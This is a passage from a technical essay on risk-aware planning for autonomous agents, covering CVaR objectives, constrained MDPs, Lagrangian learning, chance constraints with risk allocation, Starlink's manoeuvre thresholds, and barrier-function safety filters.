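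The committed agent becomes more careful once it has safely passed the early danger. Its worst tenth of outcomes is fixed at the start and includes many runs that fall into the pit early. Only the very worst of its remaining futures still belong to that tenth, so it acts as though α had fallen. The opposite happens in the storm example, where the storm makes up the whole of the worst tenth. Once the boat is in the storm, every remaining outcome belongs to that tenth, so the agent acts as though α had risen to 1 and makes the same choice as a risk-neutral agent.

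An observer who saw only this agent's choices might think it was committing the gambler's fallacy, because it takes more risk after bad luck. In *Peril, Prudence and Planning as Risk, Avoidance and Worry*, Dayan discusses "justified gambler's fallacies" as one kind of risk-avoidant choice that CVaR can help explain, and connects planning under CVaR with ruminative thinking. It is still unclear which of the three agents most resembles people. Gagne and Dayan found that CVaR helped explain many people's choices in a standard two-step experiment, but the experiment could not distinguish between the three agents.

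### Carrying a cost budget

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a way to compute the committed plan in 2011. It builds on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which the agent sets aside a reserve ν and pays 1/α for each unit of expected overrun. The planner adds one number to the state, the part s of the reserve that remains after the costs so far. It then works backwards:

Jₜ(x, s) = minimum over u of E[ Jₜ₊₁( f(x, u, W), s − cost(x, u) ) ]

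At the end of the run, J is the amount by which total cost exceeds the reserve ν, or zero if it does not. After calculating J backward to the first step, the planner chooses the ν that minimises ν + J₀(x, ν)/α.

In the storm example, with a reserve of zero, the expected overrun once in the storm is 5 for pressing on and 10 for turning back, so the agent presses on and the total is 5. With a reserve of 10, turning back uses exactly the reserve, while pressing on has an expected overrun of 4.5, so the agent turns back and the total is 10. The best reserve is zero. The planner should try the whole range of reserves, because the total stays at 10 for reserves between about 5.3 and 10, and a search that starts at 8 and follows the slope downhill would get stuck there.

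Once the planner has fixed the reserve, the rest is an ordinary expected-cost problem, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. But it has to track how much of the reserve it has used, and two boats in the same storm may act differently because one has used more of its reserve. The stormwater problem took so long to solve because the remaining reserve can take any value over a wide range.

### A shortcut with an error in it

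In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed adding a risk level to the state instead of a cost budget. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid. Researchers also believed that one calculation would give the best policy for every starting risk level α.

The method uses CVaR's worst-case form, in which an imaginary opponent may make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. The opponent can divide this increase between the chance of a storm and the chances of what happens in one. If it raises the probability of a state from p to ζ, the agent in that state faces a CVaR with a tail fraction of αζ/p. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.1, making the storm certain raises the tail fraction from 0.1 to 1, as before. For a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, decomposing CVaR in this way gives its exact value.

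Chow and colleagues also used it to choose the policy. Other researchers adopted their method widely, including for planning the motion of automated vehicles, and generally accepted that a fine enough grid would give the best policy. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this is false however fine the grid. (They thank Chow for comments that inspired the paper.)

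Their counterexample has a single decision. With equal probability, the agent starts in a state with a reward of 10 or in one where it must choose between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and the safe action gives 0. At α = 0.5, the agent's objective is to maximize its average reward over the worst half of outcomes.

If the agent gambles, the worst half of runs consists of the 20% that lose 50 and another 30% that pay 10, so the CVaR is −14. If it plays safe, every run in the worst half pays 0, so the CVaR is higher, at 0, and the agent should play safe.

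The risk-level program gives a different answer. In the table below, ζ is the opponent's probability for the state with a choice.

| ζ | Value if the agent gambles | Value if it plays safe | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

To find the true CVaR of each action, the planner takes the lowest value in that action's column, which gives −14 and 0, and then picks the better action. The program reverses these steps, taking the larger value in each row and then the lowest of those, which is 4. In effect, this lets the agent respond to the opponent's move, so the program reports a value that no real policy can achieve.

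At the program's solution, the two actions have equal value, because the opponent lowers the agent's value most by choosing the ζ at which neither action is better for the agent. Here the tail fraction is 0.6, and both actions have a CVaR of 0 at that level. If the program breaks the tie in favour of gambling, it returns a policy whose real CVaR is −14 while reporting a value of 4. On a grid that does not include 0.6, rounding may decide which action the agent takes.

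Hau and colleagues also found that a version of the method does work for VaR. In the formula for VaR, the planner chooses the risk levels to maximize the value. The agent also maximizes the value, so the order in which they choose doesn't matter. The cost-budget method is also unaffected.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) define the *evaluation gap* as the value the program gives a policy minus the policy's true CVaR. For gains, the gap is never negative, so any error is an overestimate. The gap is zero only if the planner can give every state a risk level that both fits the true worst case and leads the policy to take the action it actually takes.

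Hau and colleagues' example fails this test even if we break the tie in favor of the safe action. The policy takes the safe action at risk levels up to 0.6 and gambles above that. If the agent takes the safe action, the true worst case puts all the weight on the state with a choice. That requires a risk level of 1, at which the policy would gamble. No risk level meets both conditions, and the program returns 4 for a policy whose true value is 0.

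Godbout and Durand also prove that a single policy cannot always serve every starting α. In their three-action example, starting at α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 can bring the agent to the same state with the same risk level of 0.5, yet each starting α requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution. They describe the cost-budget method as also limited to one starting α, but that method uses α only when the planner chooses the reserve, so one table of expected overruns can serve every α if it covers a wide enough range of reserves.

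### When the agent cannot see its state

So far the agent has known whether it was in a storm, but a robot with poor sensors may not know how close it is to an obstacle. It has to plan from a *belief*, which is a probability for each state it might be in. An average over the belief can hide a small chance that the robot is already in danger.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR to this uncertainty alone. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. The agent scores each step by the average cost over the worst fraction α of the states it might be in, and it minimises the expected sum of these scores. Because the objective is still an expected sum, an engineer can keep an existing planner and change only how it calculates the cost of a step.

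They compared this method with expected cost and with nested CVaR over future beliefs. Each objective ran on two tree-search planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, which made six planners in all. The tests used α = 0.1 and 500 runs for each planner in each of four simulated environments:

- LightDark, where a robot has to reach a goal past obstacles that cost 400 with probability 0.1;
- Push, where it has to push an object to a goal near an obstacle that costs 50 with probability 0.1;
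- LaserTag, a pursuit through two danger areas that pay 10 with probability 0.9 and cost 90 with probability 0.1;
- PacMan, where the agent has to avoid two ghosts and a collision costs 100 with probability 0.2.

The table gives the average number of collisions per run, or of steps inside a danger area in LaserTag.

| Environment and planner | Expected cost | Nested CVaR | CVaR of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
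| LightDark, PFT-DPW | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| LightDark, POMCPOW | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Push, PFT-DPW | 2.83 | 3.60 | 1.78 |
| Push, POMCPOW | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| LaserTag, PFT-DPW | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| LaserTag, POMCPOW | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| PacMan, PFT-DPW | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| PacMan, POMCPOW | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Applying CVaR to each step reduced danger in every row compared with using expected cost. In LightDark and LaserTag, every planner still always reached its goal. In Push, the object had to pass near the obstacle, and the agent often made a detour or gave up. Collisions fell by about 40%, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 68% to 27% with PFT-DPW and from 64% to 33% with POMCPOW. Pariente and Indelman regard this as the expected result of choosing α = 0.1, and say that values between 0.1 and 1 give a less extreme trade-off.

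Nested CVaR did better on that trade-off with POMCPOW, where it had fewer collisions than the expected-cost objective and reached the goal in 71% of runs. With PFT-DPW it had more collisions than the expected-cost objective and reached the goal less often, so the result depended heavily on the planner. Nesting also makes sampling errors harder to control. The error bound for nested CVaR can grow by a factor of 1/α at every step, or 100,000 over five steps at α = 0.1. With CVaR applied to each step, the factor enters the bound only once.

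The comparison favours the new method in some respects. Pariente and Indelman tuned all six planners for the sum of per-step CVaRs, which is the new method's objective. LaserTag's danger areas had an average cost of zero, so a risk-neutral planner had no reason to avoid them, and a designer who thought them dangerous could have raised the penalty. None of the planners committed to a plan by minimising the CVaR of the total cost. However, Pariente and Indelman report that their method had the best CVaR of the total cost in all four environments.

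They also acknowledge that the objective may underestimate the risk of a whole run when costs at different steps tend to rise together. With perfect sensors, it reduces to expected cost. The boat's agent can see the storm, so under this objective it would keep going.

### Must a rational agent be time-consistent?

Gagne and Dayan call time consistency "the most basic requirement for long-run planning", because an agent without it can't rely on its future self to carry out its plans. The storm example shows how this can lead to a worse result. Suppose the agent can cancel the trip at a cost of 7. If a reapplied agent expects to press on, it calculates a CVaR of 5 and sails, but then turns back in the storm, which makes the true CVaR 10. If it foresees that it will turn back, it cancels, at a cost of 7. The committed agent sails with a CVaR of 5, so the reapplied agent does worse in both cases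 by the standard that both agents use in harbour.

On the other hand, the committed agent's choice in the storm is hard to defend. It accepts a 5% chance of losing 100 to save 10 because its calculation included calm trips that can no longer happen. Another agent with the same α that started its trip in the middle of the storm would turn back, although both face the same future. If a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen, the agent that changes its plan is right, and time consistency is a convenience that makes backward planning possible and lets the agent predict its own behaviour.

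The nested agent keeps its plans and ignores what can no longer happen, but it may prefer to avoid free information. If it covers the barometer and chooses a course before learning the weather, no storm warning divides the trip into steps, and pressing on has a score of 5. With the barometer in view, the best score is 10. The nested agent would therefore accept up to 5 in extra cost to keep the barometer covered, and so would a reapplied agent that foresaw its own change of mind. Time consistency alone does not rule this out. Expected cost and exponential cost do, because each averages a fixed function of the total cost, but neither lets the designer specify the worst tenth of outcomes as the target.

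For a machine, the dispute is more about what the designer has promised than about rationality. If a safety rule concerns the average cost of the worst tenth of trips, only the committed plan is sure to minimise it, and a machine can be made to follow that plan even when planning afresh would produce a different one. The designer still has to decide where a trip begins, because a drone may need to behave differently depending on whether the rule applies to single flights, days or its whole working life. A controller that plans again at every step must also carry its remaining reserve forward from one plan to the next, or it will unintentionally become a reapplied agent.

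## Limits on the probability of failure

Many safety rules limit the probability of failure instead of setting a penalty for catastrophe or averaging over the worst outcomes. An operator might accept failure on at most one trip in a hundred and otherwise want the lowest-cost policy. The designer then doesn't have to choose the penalty K, although the limit still implies one. The rule must also state whether the limit applies to a single decision, a trip or a fleet, because one chance in a hundred means something different for each.

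### Planning with a limit

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with at least one extra cost whose average the agent must keep below a limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) write in *CRAX* that limiting expected total cost is the most common approach in safe reinforcement learning. To limit the probability of catastrophe, the designer sets the extra cost to 1 when the system enters the inescapable failure state and 0 otherwise.

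With finitely many states and actions, the planner can write the problem as a *linear program*, which minimises one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. The unknowns are frequencies. Let n(x, u) be the expected number of times in a run that the agent is in state x and takes action u, and let d(x, u) be the probability that this action leads straight to failure. The program is

minimise Σ n(x, u)·cost(x, u)

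subject to Σ n(x, u)·d(x, u) ≤ δ

and, for every state y that does not end the run, Σ n(y, u) = start(y) + Σ n(x, u)·P(y | x, u)

with no n(x, u) below zero. Here δ is the limit, start(y) is the probability of starting in y, and P(y | x, u) is the probability of moving from x to y. The last condition makes the agent act in each state as often as it arrives there. To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides each n(x, u) by the total for its state, which gives the probability of choosing u in x.

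These probabilities need not be 0 or 1, so the best policy may be random. With a single limit, though, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most one state.

### Two routes and a coin

Suppose a vehicle can take a short route, which costs 1 and fails with probability 0.02, or a long one, which costs 10 and never fails. The probability of failure must not exceed 0.01, so the vehicle cannot always take the short route. The linear program's solution is to take each route with probability 0.5. This gives a failure probability of exactly 0.01 and an expected cost of 5.5, compared with 10 for always taking the long route.

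If the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.011, the vehicle could take the short route 55% of the time, which would save 0.45, or 450 per unit of failure probability. A designer can use this figure, the limit's *multiplier*, to check whether the limit is plausible. An operator who would pay 5,000 to prevent one failure should choose a stricter limit, because preventing one here would cost only 450.

No penalty K for failure singles out the policy that the limit selects. With a penalty, the short route has an expected cost of 1 + 0.02K, and the long route still costs 10. The agent therefore always takes the short route when K is below 450, failing 2% of the time, and always takes the long route when K is above 450. At exactly 450, both routes and every mixture of them have an expected cost of 10, so the agent has no reason to choose between the routes with a fair coin rather than a biased one.

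A designer can also forbid coin tosses, so that the vehicle has to take the long route, at an extra cost of 4.5 per trip. In larger problems, forbidding coin tosses makes planning harder, because the linear program becomes a mixed-integer one, in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) credit Dolgov and Durfee with this method in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*.

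### Limits that hold only on average

For someone who operates a thousand vehicles, the coin toss is easy to defend. About ten vehicles fail per thousand trips, as if every trip had a 1% risk, and the operator saves 4,500. But a passenger whose toss selected the short route faces a 2% chance of dying, twice the stated limit, even though a completely safe route is available. An agent that solved the problem again then would toss the coin again. The CVaR agent in the storm was inconsistent in the same way, since it kept to its plan because of outcomes that could no longer happen.

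When failure is final, how often the agent chooses at random also matters. A vehicle that picks its route at random before each of 100 trips has a 37% chance of surviving them all, while one that picks at random once and keeps to that route has a 57% chance. Both have a 1% chance of failing on the first trip. A designer who cares about the vehicle's whole life should therefore limit the probability that it fails at any point in that life.

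Averaging can hide differences between situations too. If storms come on one day in ten, an agent can have a 10% chance of failure in every storm and still meet an overall limit of 1%, if it never fails in calm weather. Tomilin and colleagues require their limit to hold from every starting state, but they test it on the average of 128 evaluation episodes.

An average limit seems acceptable when the failures are interchangeable and the operator bears the loss, as with delivery drones. When a person bears the loss, the limit should apply to the route that person takes, even though this adds 4.5 per trip.

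Ono and colleagues object that constrained Markov decision processes limit only expected costs, not the probability of breaking a constraint. If a run incurs a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and no other cost, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. But the objection applies to most experiments, where the cost accumulates with every unsafe moment. A limit of 25 on the average cost then allows a tenth of runs to reach 250 if the rest incur no cost.

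Agents that exceed a cost limit can exceed it by a wide margin. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports 1,200 test episodes of simulated driving by agents trained to respect a cost limit. The cost exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2%, or nearly two-thirds of the violations. A version that also used signals from a vision-language model was not detectably better.

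Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive limits for wear or battery use, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so the agent should aim for a probability of zero. That is reasonable when some policy can achieve zero. No policy can under normally distributed gusts, so a limit of zero would rule out every policy. Ono and colleagues assume such gusts, so their passengers have to accept some risk but can choose how much.

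### Learning the price by trial and error

A program that learns from experience doesn't know in advance that the right price in the two-route problem is 450. The usual method is to start with a guess λ, train the agent with λ as its penalty, measure the extra cost and adjust:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η·(measured cost − limit) )

where η sets the size of the adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. It rises while the agent is over the limit and can fall once the agent is well within it.

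Suppose λ starts at zero and η is 1,000. The agent takes the short route and its failure rate is 0.01 over the limit, so λ rises by 10 in each round of training. λ reaches 450 after 45 rounds, and until then the agent fails at twice the permitted rate.

Real agents also take time to change their behaviour. If this one responds to the value of λ from 20 rounds earlier, it stays on the short route until round 65, when λ has reached 650. It then switches to the long route, and λ falls to 250 before the agent switches back. From then on, the agent alternates between the routes, spending 40 rounds on each. Its long-run failure rate is exactly at the limit, but while it is on the short route it fails twice as often as the limit allows.

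Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, call such overshoot and oscillation inherent to this way of learning. They treat the multiplier as the control input of a feedback loop. The standard rule only accumulates past violations, so the multiplier rises late and then stays high for too long. They damp the swings by adding a term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing, as in the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers common in industry.

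*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) trains an agent to reach a minimum level of task success at the lowest cost. An untrained agent can't yet do the task, so the multiplier on this constraint grows immediately, and large swings in it can destabilise learning. As a remedy, the paper adjusts the relative weights of reward and cost while keeping their combined size bounded.

A limit of zero creates a different problem. The measured cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can only rise. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. If it starts too low, the agent may remain unsafe, and if it starts too high, the agent may stay too cautious permanently.

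If the agent trains on a real mountain road, it has real accidents in the first 65 rounds, and a guarantee about the final policy doesn't cover them.

### What the algorithms achieve

Wagner and colleagues compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Every competing method had a cost limit of zero. In the Car Goal task, a car has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The table shows results for seven of the methods, averaged over five training runs of 20 million steps each.

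| Method | How it handles the limit | Reward | Cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | Projects each update back towards the permitted policies | 6.1 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | Similar, with a simpler calculation | 6.0 | 86 | 27% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 2.6 | 54 | 45% |
| SB-TRPO | Requires part of the largest possible cost reduction at each update | 2.1 | 18 | 66% |
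| TRPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 0.29 | 16 | 75% |
| CPO | Only reduces cost while over the limit | −0.89 | 13 | 82% |
| C-TRPO | Like CPO, with a barrier around unsafe policies | −2.1 | 8.5 | 89% |

Each method in the table is safer than the one above it but earns less reward, and none came close to the limit of zero. Even C-TRPO, whose reward was negative, had a violation in one episode out of nine. SB-TRPO is the best choice if one requires both a positive reward and a reasonable share of safe episodes, but it still had a violation in a third of its episodes. Wagner and colleagues recommend pairing it with further safeguards in deployment. On an easier task, in which a hopping robot has to stay below a speed limit, SB-TRPO, CPO and several other methods completed essentially every episode without a violation.

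Loosening the limit did not help much either. When Wagner and colleagues raised it from 0 to 15 for the competing methods, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks but earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, their reward rose modestly.

Tomilin and colleagues obtained a very different ranking on CRAX, a set of eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations, more often than any other method, but it earned the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O, which gradually raises its penalty on violations, did so in eight and met the limit in 71%. PPO trained without the limit met it in 12%.

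PPO-Lagrangian looks safer here partly because the test was easier to pass. Training lasted 500 million steps, and a policy counted as safe if its average cost was below 25, so a policy with some violation in every episode could pass.

Results at the end of training also don't show earlier violations. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods at the lowest difficulty. On a task where a humanoid robot must run below a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. PID control, as intended, produced smaller violations than the plain multiplier on every task where either had any. In *SteinGate* (2026), agents trained with multipliers also spent sustained periods above the limit.

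### From a probability to a margin

Engineers who have a model of the disturbance can often limit the probability of failure without trial and error. A *chance constraint* requires that this probability be at most δ. In an example from Ono and colleagues, a small personal aircraft has to fly from Provincetown to Bedford with at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

In the edge problem, a chance constraint requires a margin equal to the quantile introduced earlier. For normally distributed gusts, this margin is 3.72 standard deviations at δ = 10⁻⁴ and 4.99 at δ = 3 × 10⁻⁷, so a limit more than 300 times stricter increases the margin by only about a third.

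The same calculation works for a vehicle near a straight wall. If the vehicle's predicted position has a normal distribution, the planner shifts the wall inwards by

(standard deviation of the position towards the wall) × (number of standard deviations for δ)

and keeps the planned path on the safe side of the shifted wall. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, note that this conversion is exact. The random problem becomes an ordinary one with slightly less room.

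If the agent knows only the mean and standard deviation of the gusts and plans for the worst distribution that fits them, it needs a safety margin of 100 standard deviations for δ = 10⁻⁴ and about 1,800 for δ = 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Under a chance constraint, the agent also chooses a margin of 3.72 whatever the action cost c per unit of margin, even when c is close to zero. With c = 1, the multiplier at that margin is about 2,500, and a risk-neutral agent with K = 2,500 would choose the same margin. At δ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ the multiplier is about 640,000. A penalty can reproduce the limit here, unlike in the two-route problem, because each extra bit of margin removes less risk than the one before. If the agent can have at most three units of margin, no choice satisfies either limit, and the designer has to specify in advance what the agent should do in that case.

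### Sharing the risk among many steps

A vehicle that passes obstacles for ten steps can fail at any step. To find the exact probability that it fails at least once, the planner would have to integrate over all ten positions together, which is rarely practical. The planner can instead bound this probability with *Boole's inequality*, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the ten failure probabilities add up to at most 0.01, the probability of failure during the whole trip is also at most 0.01.

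The simplest choice is to give each step an equal share of 0.001, which requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations at every step. If only two steps pass near an obstacle and the risk at the other eight is negligible, each of the two can have almost 0.005, which requires a margin of only 2.58 standard deviations.

Ono and colleagues call this *risk allocation* and illustrate it with a racing driver whose probability of hitting the wall must not exceed 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and takes most of the permitted risk at the corner.

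With the best allocation, a small increase in risk reduces the cost by the same amount wherever the driver takes it. Suppose each unit of margin adds 10 to the cost at the corner and 1 on the straight, and the total risk is limited to 0.01. Splitting the risk equally gives a margin of 2.58 at both places and a total cost of 28.3. The best split assigns about 93% of the risk to the corner, which gives margins of 2.35 at the corner and 3.19 on the straight and a total cost of 26.7. At either place, a small increase in the permitted risk would then reduce the cost by about 400 per unit of probability, which is the multiplier of the overall limit.

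*Iterative risk allocation* finds a good division by repeated planning:

1. Divide the permitted risk equally among the steps and convert each share into a margin.
2. Find the cheapest path that keeps those margins.
3. Calculate the actual probability of failure at each step of this path.
4. Where the actual probability is well below the share, move the share part of the way down towards it.
5. Give the freed risk to the steps where the path runs right along its margin, and plan again.

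In the ten-step example, if each round halves the gap, the first round cuts the share of each of the eight distant steps from 0.001 to 0.0005. This frees 0.004, so the shares of the two close steps rise to 0.003 each and their margins shrink from 3.09 to 2.75. The margins shrink to 2.65 and 2.61 in the next two rounds and eventually settle at 2.58. The old path always satisfies the new margins, so the cost can't rise from one round to the next.

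The procedure has to start from a path that keeps the risk at each point within its share. If the vehicle must pass through a gap with room for only 2.7 standard deviations, equal shares rule out every path, so the procedure can't begin, although an unequal division would work. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in a planner for robot arms. The planner first finds a path without accounting for uncertainty and estimates the collision risk at each point. It then gives unused risk to the points that exceed their shares, makes the path keep farther from obstacles there, and plans again.

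A controller that uses feedback to correct deviations keeps the vehicle closer to its planned path, so the same share of risk requires a smaller margin. But optimising the feedback and the shares together is hard, because the margin is the product of a standard deviation that depends on the feedback and a multiplier that depends on the share. According to Marques Barbosa and Löfberg, the common approach of alternating between the two isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. They instead prepare a list of feedback rules and let the planner choose one along with the shares.

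Stronger feedback can also require more force than the vehicle can produce. Ono and colleagues therefore set aside part of the permitted risk for the chance that the controls reach their limits.

### When Boole's inequality wastes room

Boole's inequality is exact if at most one of the failures can happen on any trip. If the ten failures are independent, the true probability of any failure is 0.00996 instead of 0.01, a trivial difference. The bound is loosest when the ten failures always happen together. For example, a navigation error that shifts the whole path sideways may cause a failure either at every step or at none. The true risk is then only 0.001, a tenth of the permitted 0.01, and the vehicle keeps a margin of 3.09 standard deviations when 2.33 would be enough.

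Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the exact case, because hitting one obstacle usually excludes hitting another, and a collision at one time doesn't usually imply collisions at other times. This argument is more convincing for separate obstacles than for successive moments beside the same one. If the planner checks the position a thousand times instead of ten, each check's equal share of the allowed risk falls to 0.00001 and the margin rises to 4.26 standard deviations. The real risk hardly changes, though, because the vehicle barely moves between checks. Moving risk between steps helps only if some steps need less than their share.

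### Starlink's threshold

SpaceX's Starlink satellites manoeuvre more than a thousand times a day to avoid collisions. Each satellite manoeuvres when its estimated probability of colliding with another object exceeds a threshold. In a July report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) gives its threshold as 3 in 10 million and the industry standard as 1 in 10,000. In the edge problem, these values of δ required margins of 4.99 and 3.72 standard deviations. The margins illustrate the scale of the difference but do not model orbital collisions, where the probability depends on the sizes of both objects and the uncertainty about both orbits.

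Between December 2025 and May 2026, the satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or about one every 76 seconds. The older Gen 1 satellites made 65,137 and the Gen 2 satellites made 142,015, or about 36 and 46 per satellite per year, respectively. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, accounted for 1,809 of the manoeuvres.

The probability threshold didn't trigger all of these manoeuvres. SpaceX also uses criteria based on how closely the objects will pass, but it doesn't give the distances or say how many manoeuvres those criteria triggered. The totals therefore can't show how much extra work the lower threshold creates.

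A threshold for each encounter acts more as a weighting of collisions against manoeuvres than as a limit. If a manoeuvre removes nearly all of the risk, a risk-neutral operator makes it whenever the probability of collision times K exceeds the manoeuvre's cost. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 then treats one collision as equal to 10,000 manoeuvres, and a threshold of 3 in 10 million treats it as equal to about 3.3 million. SpaceX doesn't state such a weighting, and the distance criteria make its actual rule stricter still.

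The company says that the manoeuvres "carry considerable cost", without figures for fuel or interrupted service. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, quotes Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety. He says that satellites often dodge "ghosts", threats that exist only because forecasts are poor, and that this uses up fuel and shortens their working lives. (The errors in these probability estimates are a subject of their own.)

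A threshold for each encounter also doesn't limit the total risk. A hundred ignored encounters, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, can add up to a 1% chance. At 3 in 10 million each, it takes about 33,000 encounters to reach the same total. SpaceX doesn't report how many encounters fell below its threshold. Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham told Pultarova that some risk remains even after a manoeuvre. He puts it at about one in a million, and expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If the risks are independent, that makes at least one collision 63% likely. But his figure is higher than the 3 in 10 million that triggers a manoeuvre, so it can't be right for encounters that barely cross the threshold. With a remaining risk of one in ten million, the chance would be about 10%. An operator that wants to keep its fleet's total risk constant has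 to lower the threshold as the number of encounters grows.

The number of manoeuvres rose by 39% from the previous half-year's total of 148,696. The fleet grew too, and Sgobba notes that doubling the satellites in an orbital shell roughly quadruples the pairs that might meet. De Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, warned that SpaceX had lowered its threshold during an earlier increase in manoeuvres, which made it hard to tell whether the orbits had become more dangerous.

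Frequent manoeuvres may also make a satellite's path harder for others to predict, because each one makes earlier forecasts out of date. The evidence for this in SpaceX's report concerns other operators. Some change course at short notice without sharing their plans, and others publish forecasts that differ greatly from the paths their satellites take. SpaceX says the lack of good forecasts, particularly for satellites that manoeuvre, raises the overall risk of collision.

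SpaceX says it consistently shares its own forecasts. When another operator's satellite crosses its orbits, the two companies usually agree that the other operator will act well before the closest approach and Starlink will act later if some risk remains. This should reduce the danger that both satellites move into each other's way. However, the report doesn't measure how accurate Starlink's forecasts are or whether 207,152 manoeuvres made other operators' predictions worse, and SpaceX has an interest in the answer.

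## Safe sets and barrier functions

A chance constraint allows a small probability of failure. If the designer knows how large the disturbance can get, they can instead require that the system never fail under any disturbance up to that size. In the edge problem, a margin as large as the largest gust is enough. For an agent that acts repeatedly, no fixed margin is enough, because the room it needs also depends on its speed and how hard it can brake.

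### Working backwards from failure

The *safe set* contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. For example, a car driving towards a wall at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its state is in the safe set only if the wall is at least that far away. With a = 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car is already in what Thomas and colleagues call an irrecoverable state.

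*Reachability analysis* finds the boundary of the safe set even when no such formula exists:

1. Mark all the failure states.
2. Mark every state from which, whatever the agent does, some permitted disturbance takes the system into a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states. The unmarked states are the safe set.

For the car, the boundary consists of the states from which full braking stops it exactly at the wall. One second before it stops, the car is 2.5 metres from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. Two seconds before, it is 10 metres away at 10 m/s, and three seconds before, it is 22.5 metres away at 15 m/s. These points all satisfy d = v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall.

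A larger disturbance shrinks the safe set. If a wet road can reduce braking to anywhere between 3 and 5 m/s², we have to assume 3 m/s², and the car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

The calculation has to cover every combination of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 states, while a drone with twelve variables has 10²⁴. Engineers therefore often use a simpler test that a controller can apply only to the current state.

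### A speed limit that tightens near the boundary

A *barrier function* h is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary. The controller must keep

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive number chosen by the designer. Under this condition h can never fall below h(0)·e^(−κt), so it may approach zero but never reaches it. Far from the boundary the system may move towards it quickly. On the boundary itself, h may not decrease at all.

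In the simplest case, the agent directly sets its speed towards an edge, and h is its distance from the edge. The condition then limits the speed to κ times the distance.

| Distance from the edge | Highest speed, κ = 0.5 per second | Highest speed, κ = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 1 m/s |

At the highest permitted speed, the agent takes 4.6 seconds to get from 10 metres to 1 metre with κ = 0.5 and 1.2 seconds with κ = 2. A larger κ saves time, but the agent keeps its distance for less time and has less room for anything the model omits. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe high values as less restrictive but more myopic.

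A *safety filter* applies this condition to a controller that someone designed for another purpose. The original, or *nominal*, controller proposes an action, and the filter solves

minimise ‖u − proposed action‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh.

For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the action u. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, with a quadratic cost and a linear constraint, and a computer can solve it many times a second. The filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it. With κ = 0.5 and the edge 10 metres away, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 3 m/s unchanged and reduces 8 m/s to 5 m/s.

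Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied such programs to adaptive cruise control in 2014, and engineers have since used them for walking robots and aircraft. Choi and colleagues attribute the popularity of safety filters to their modular design, which lets one team work on performance and leave safety to a final layer. However, the filter's action cost includes only the size of the current correction, so it omits a delay that grows with every correction.

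### What the guarantee assumes

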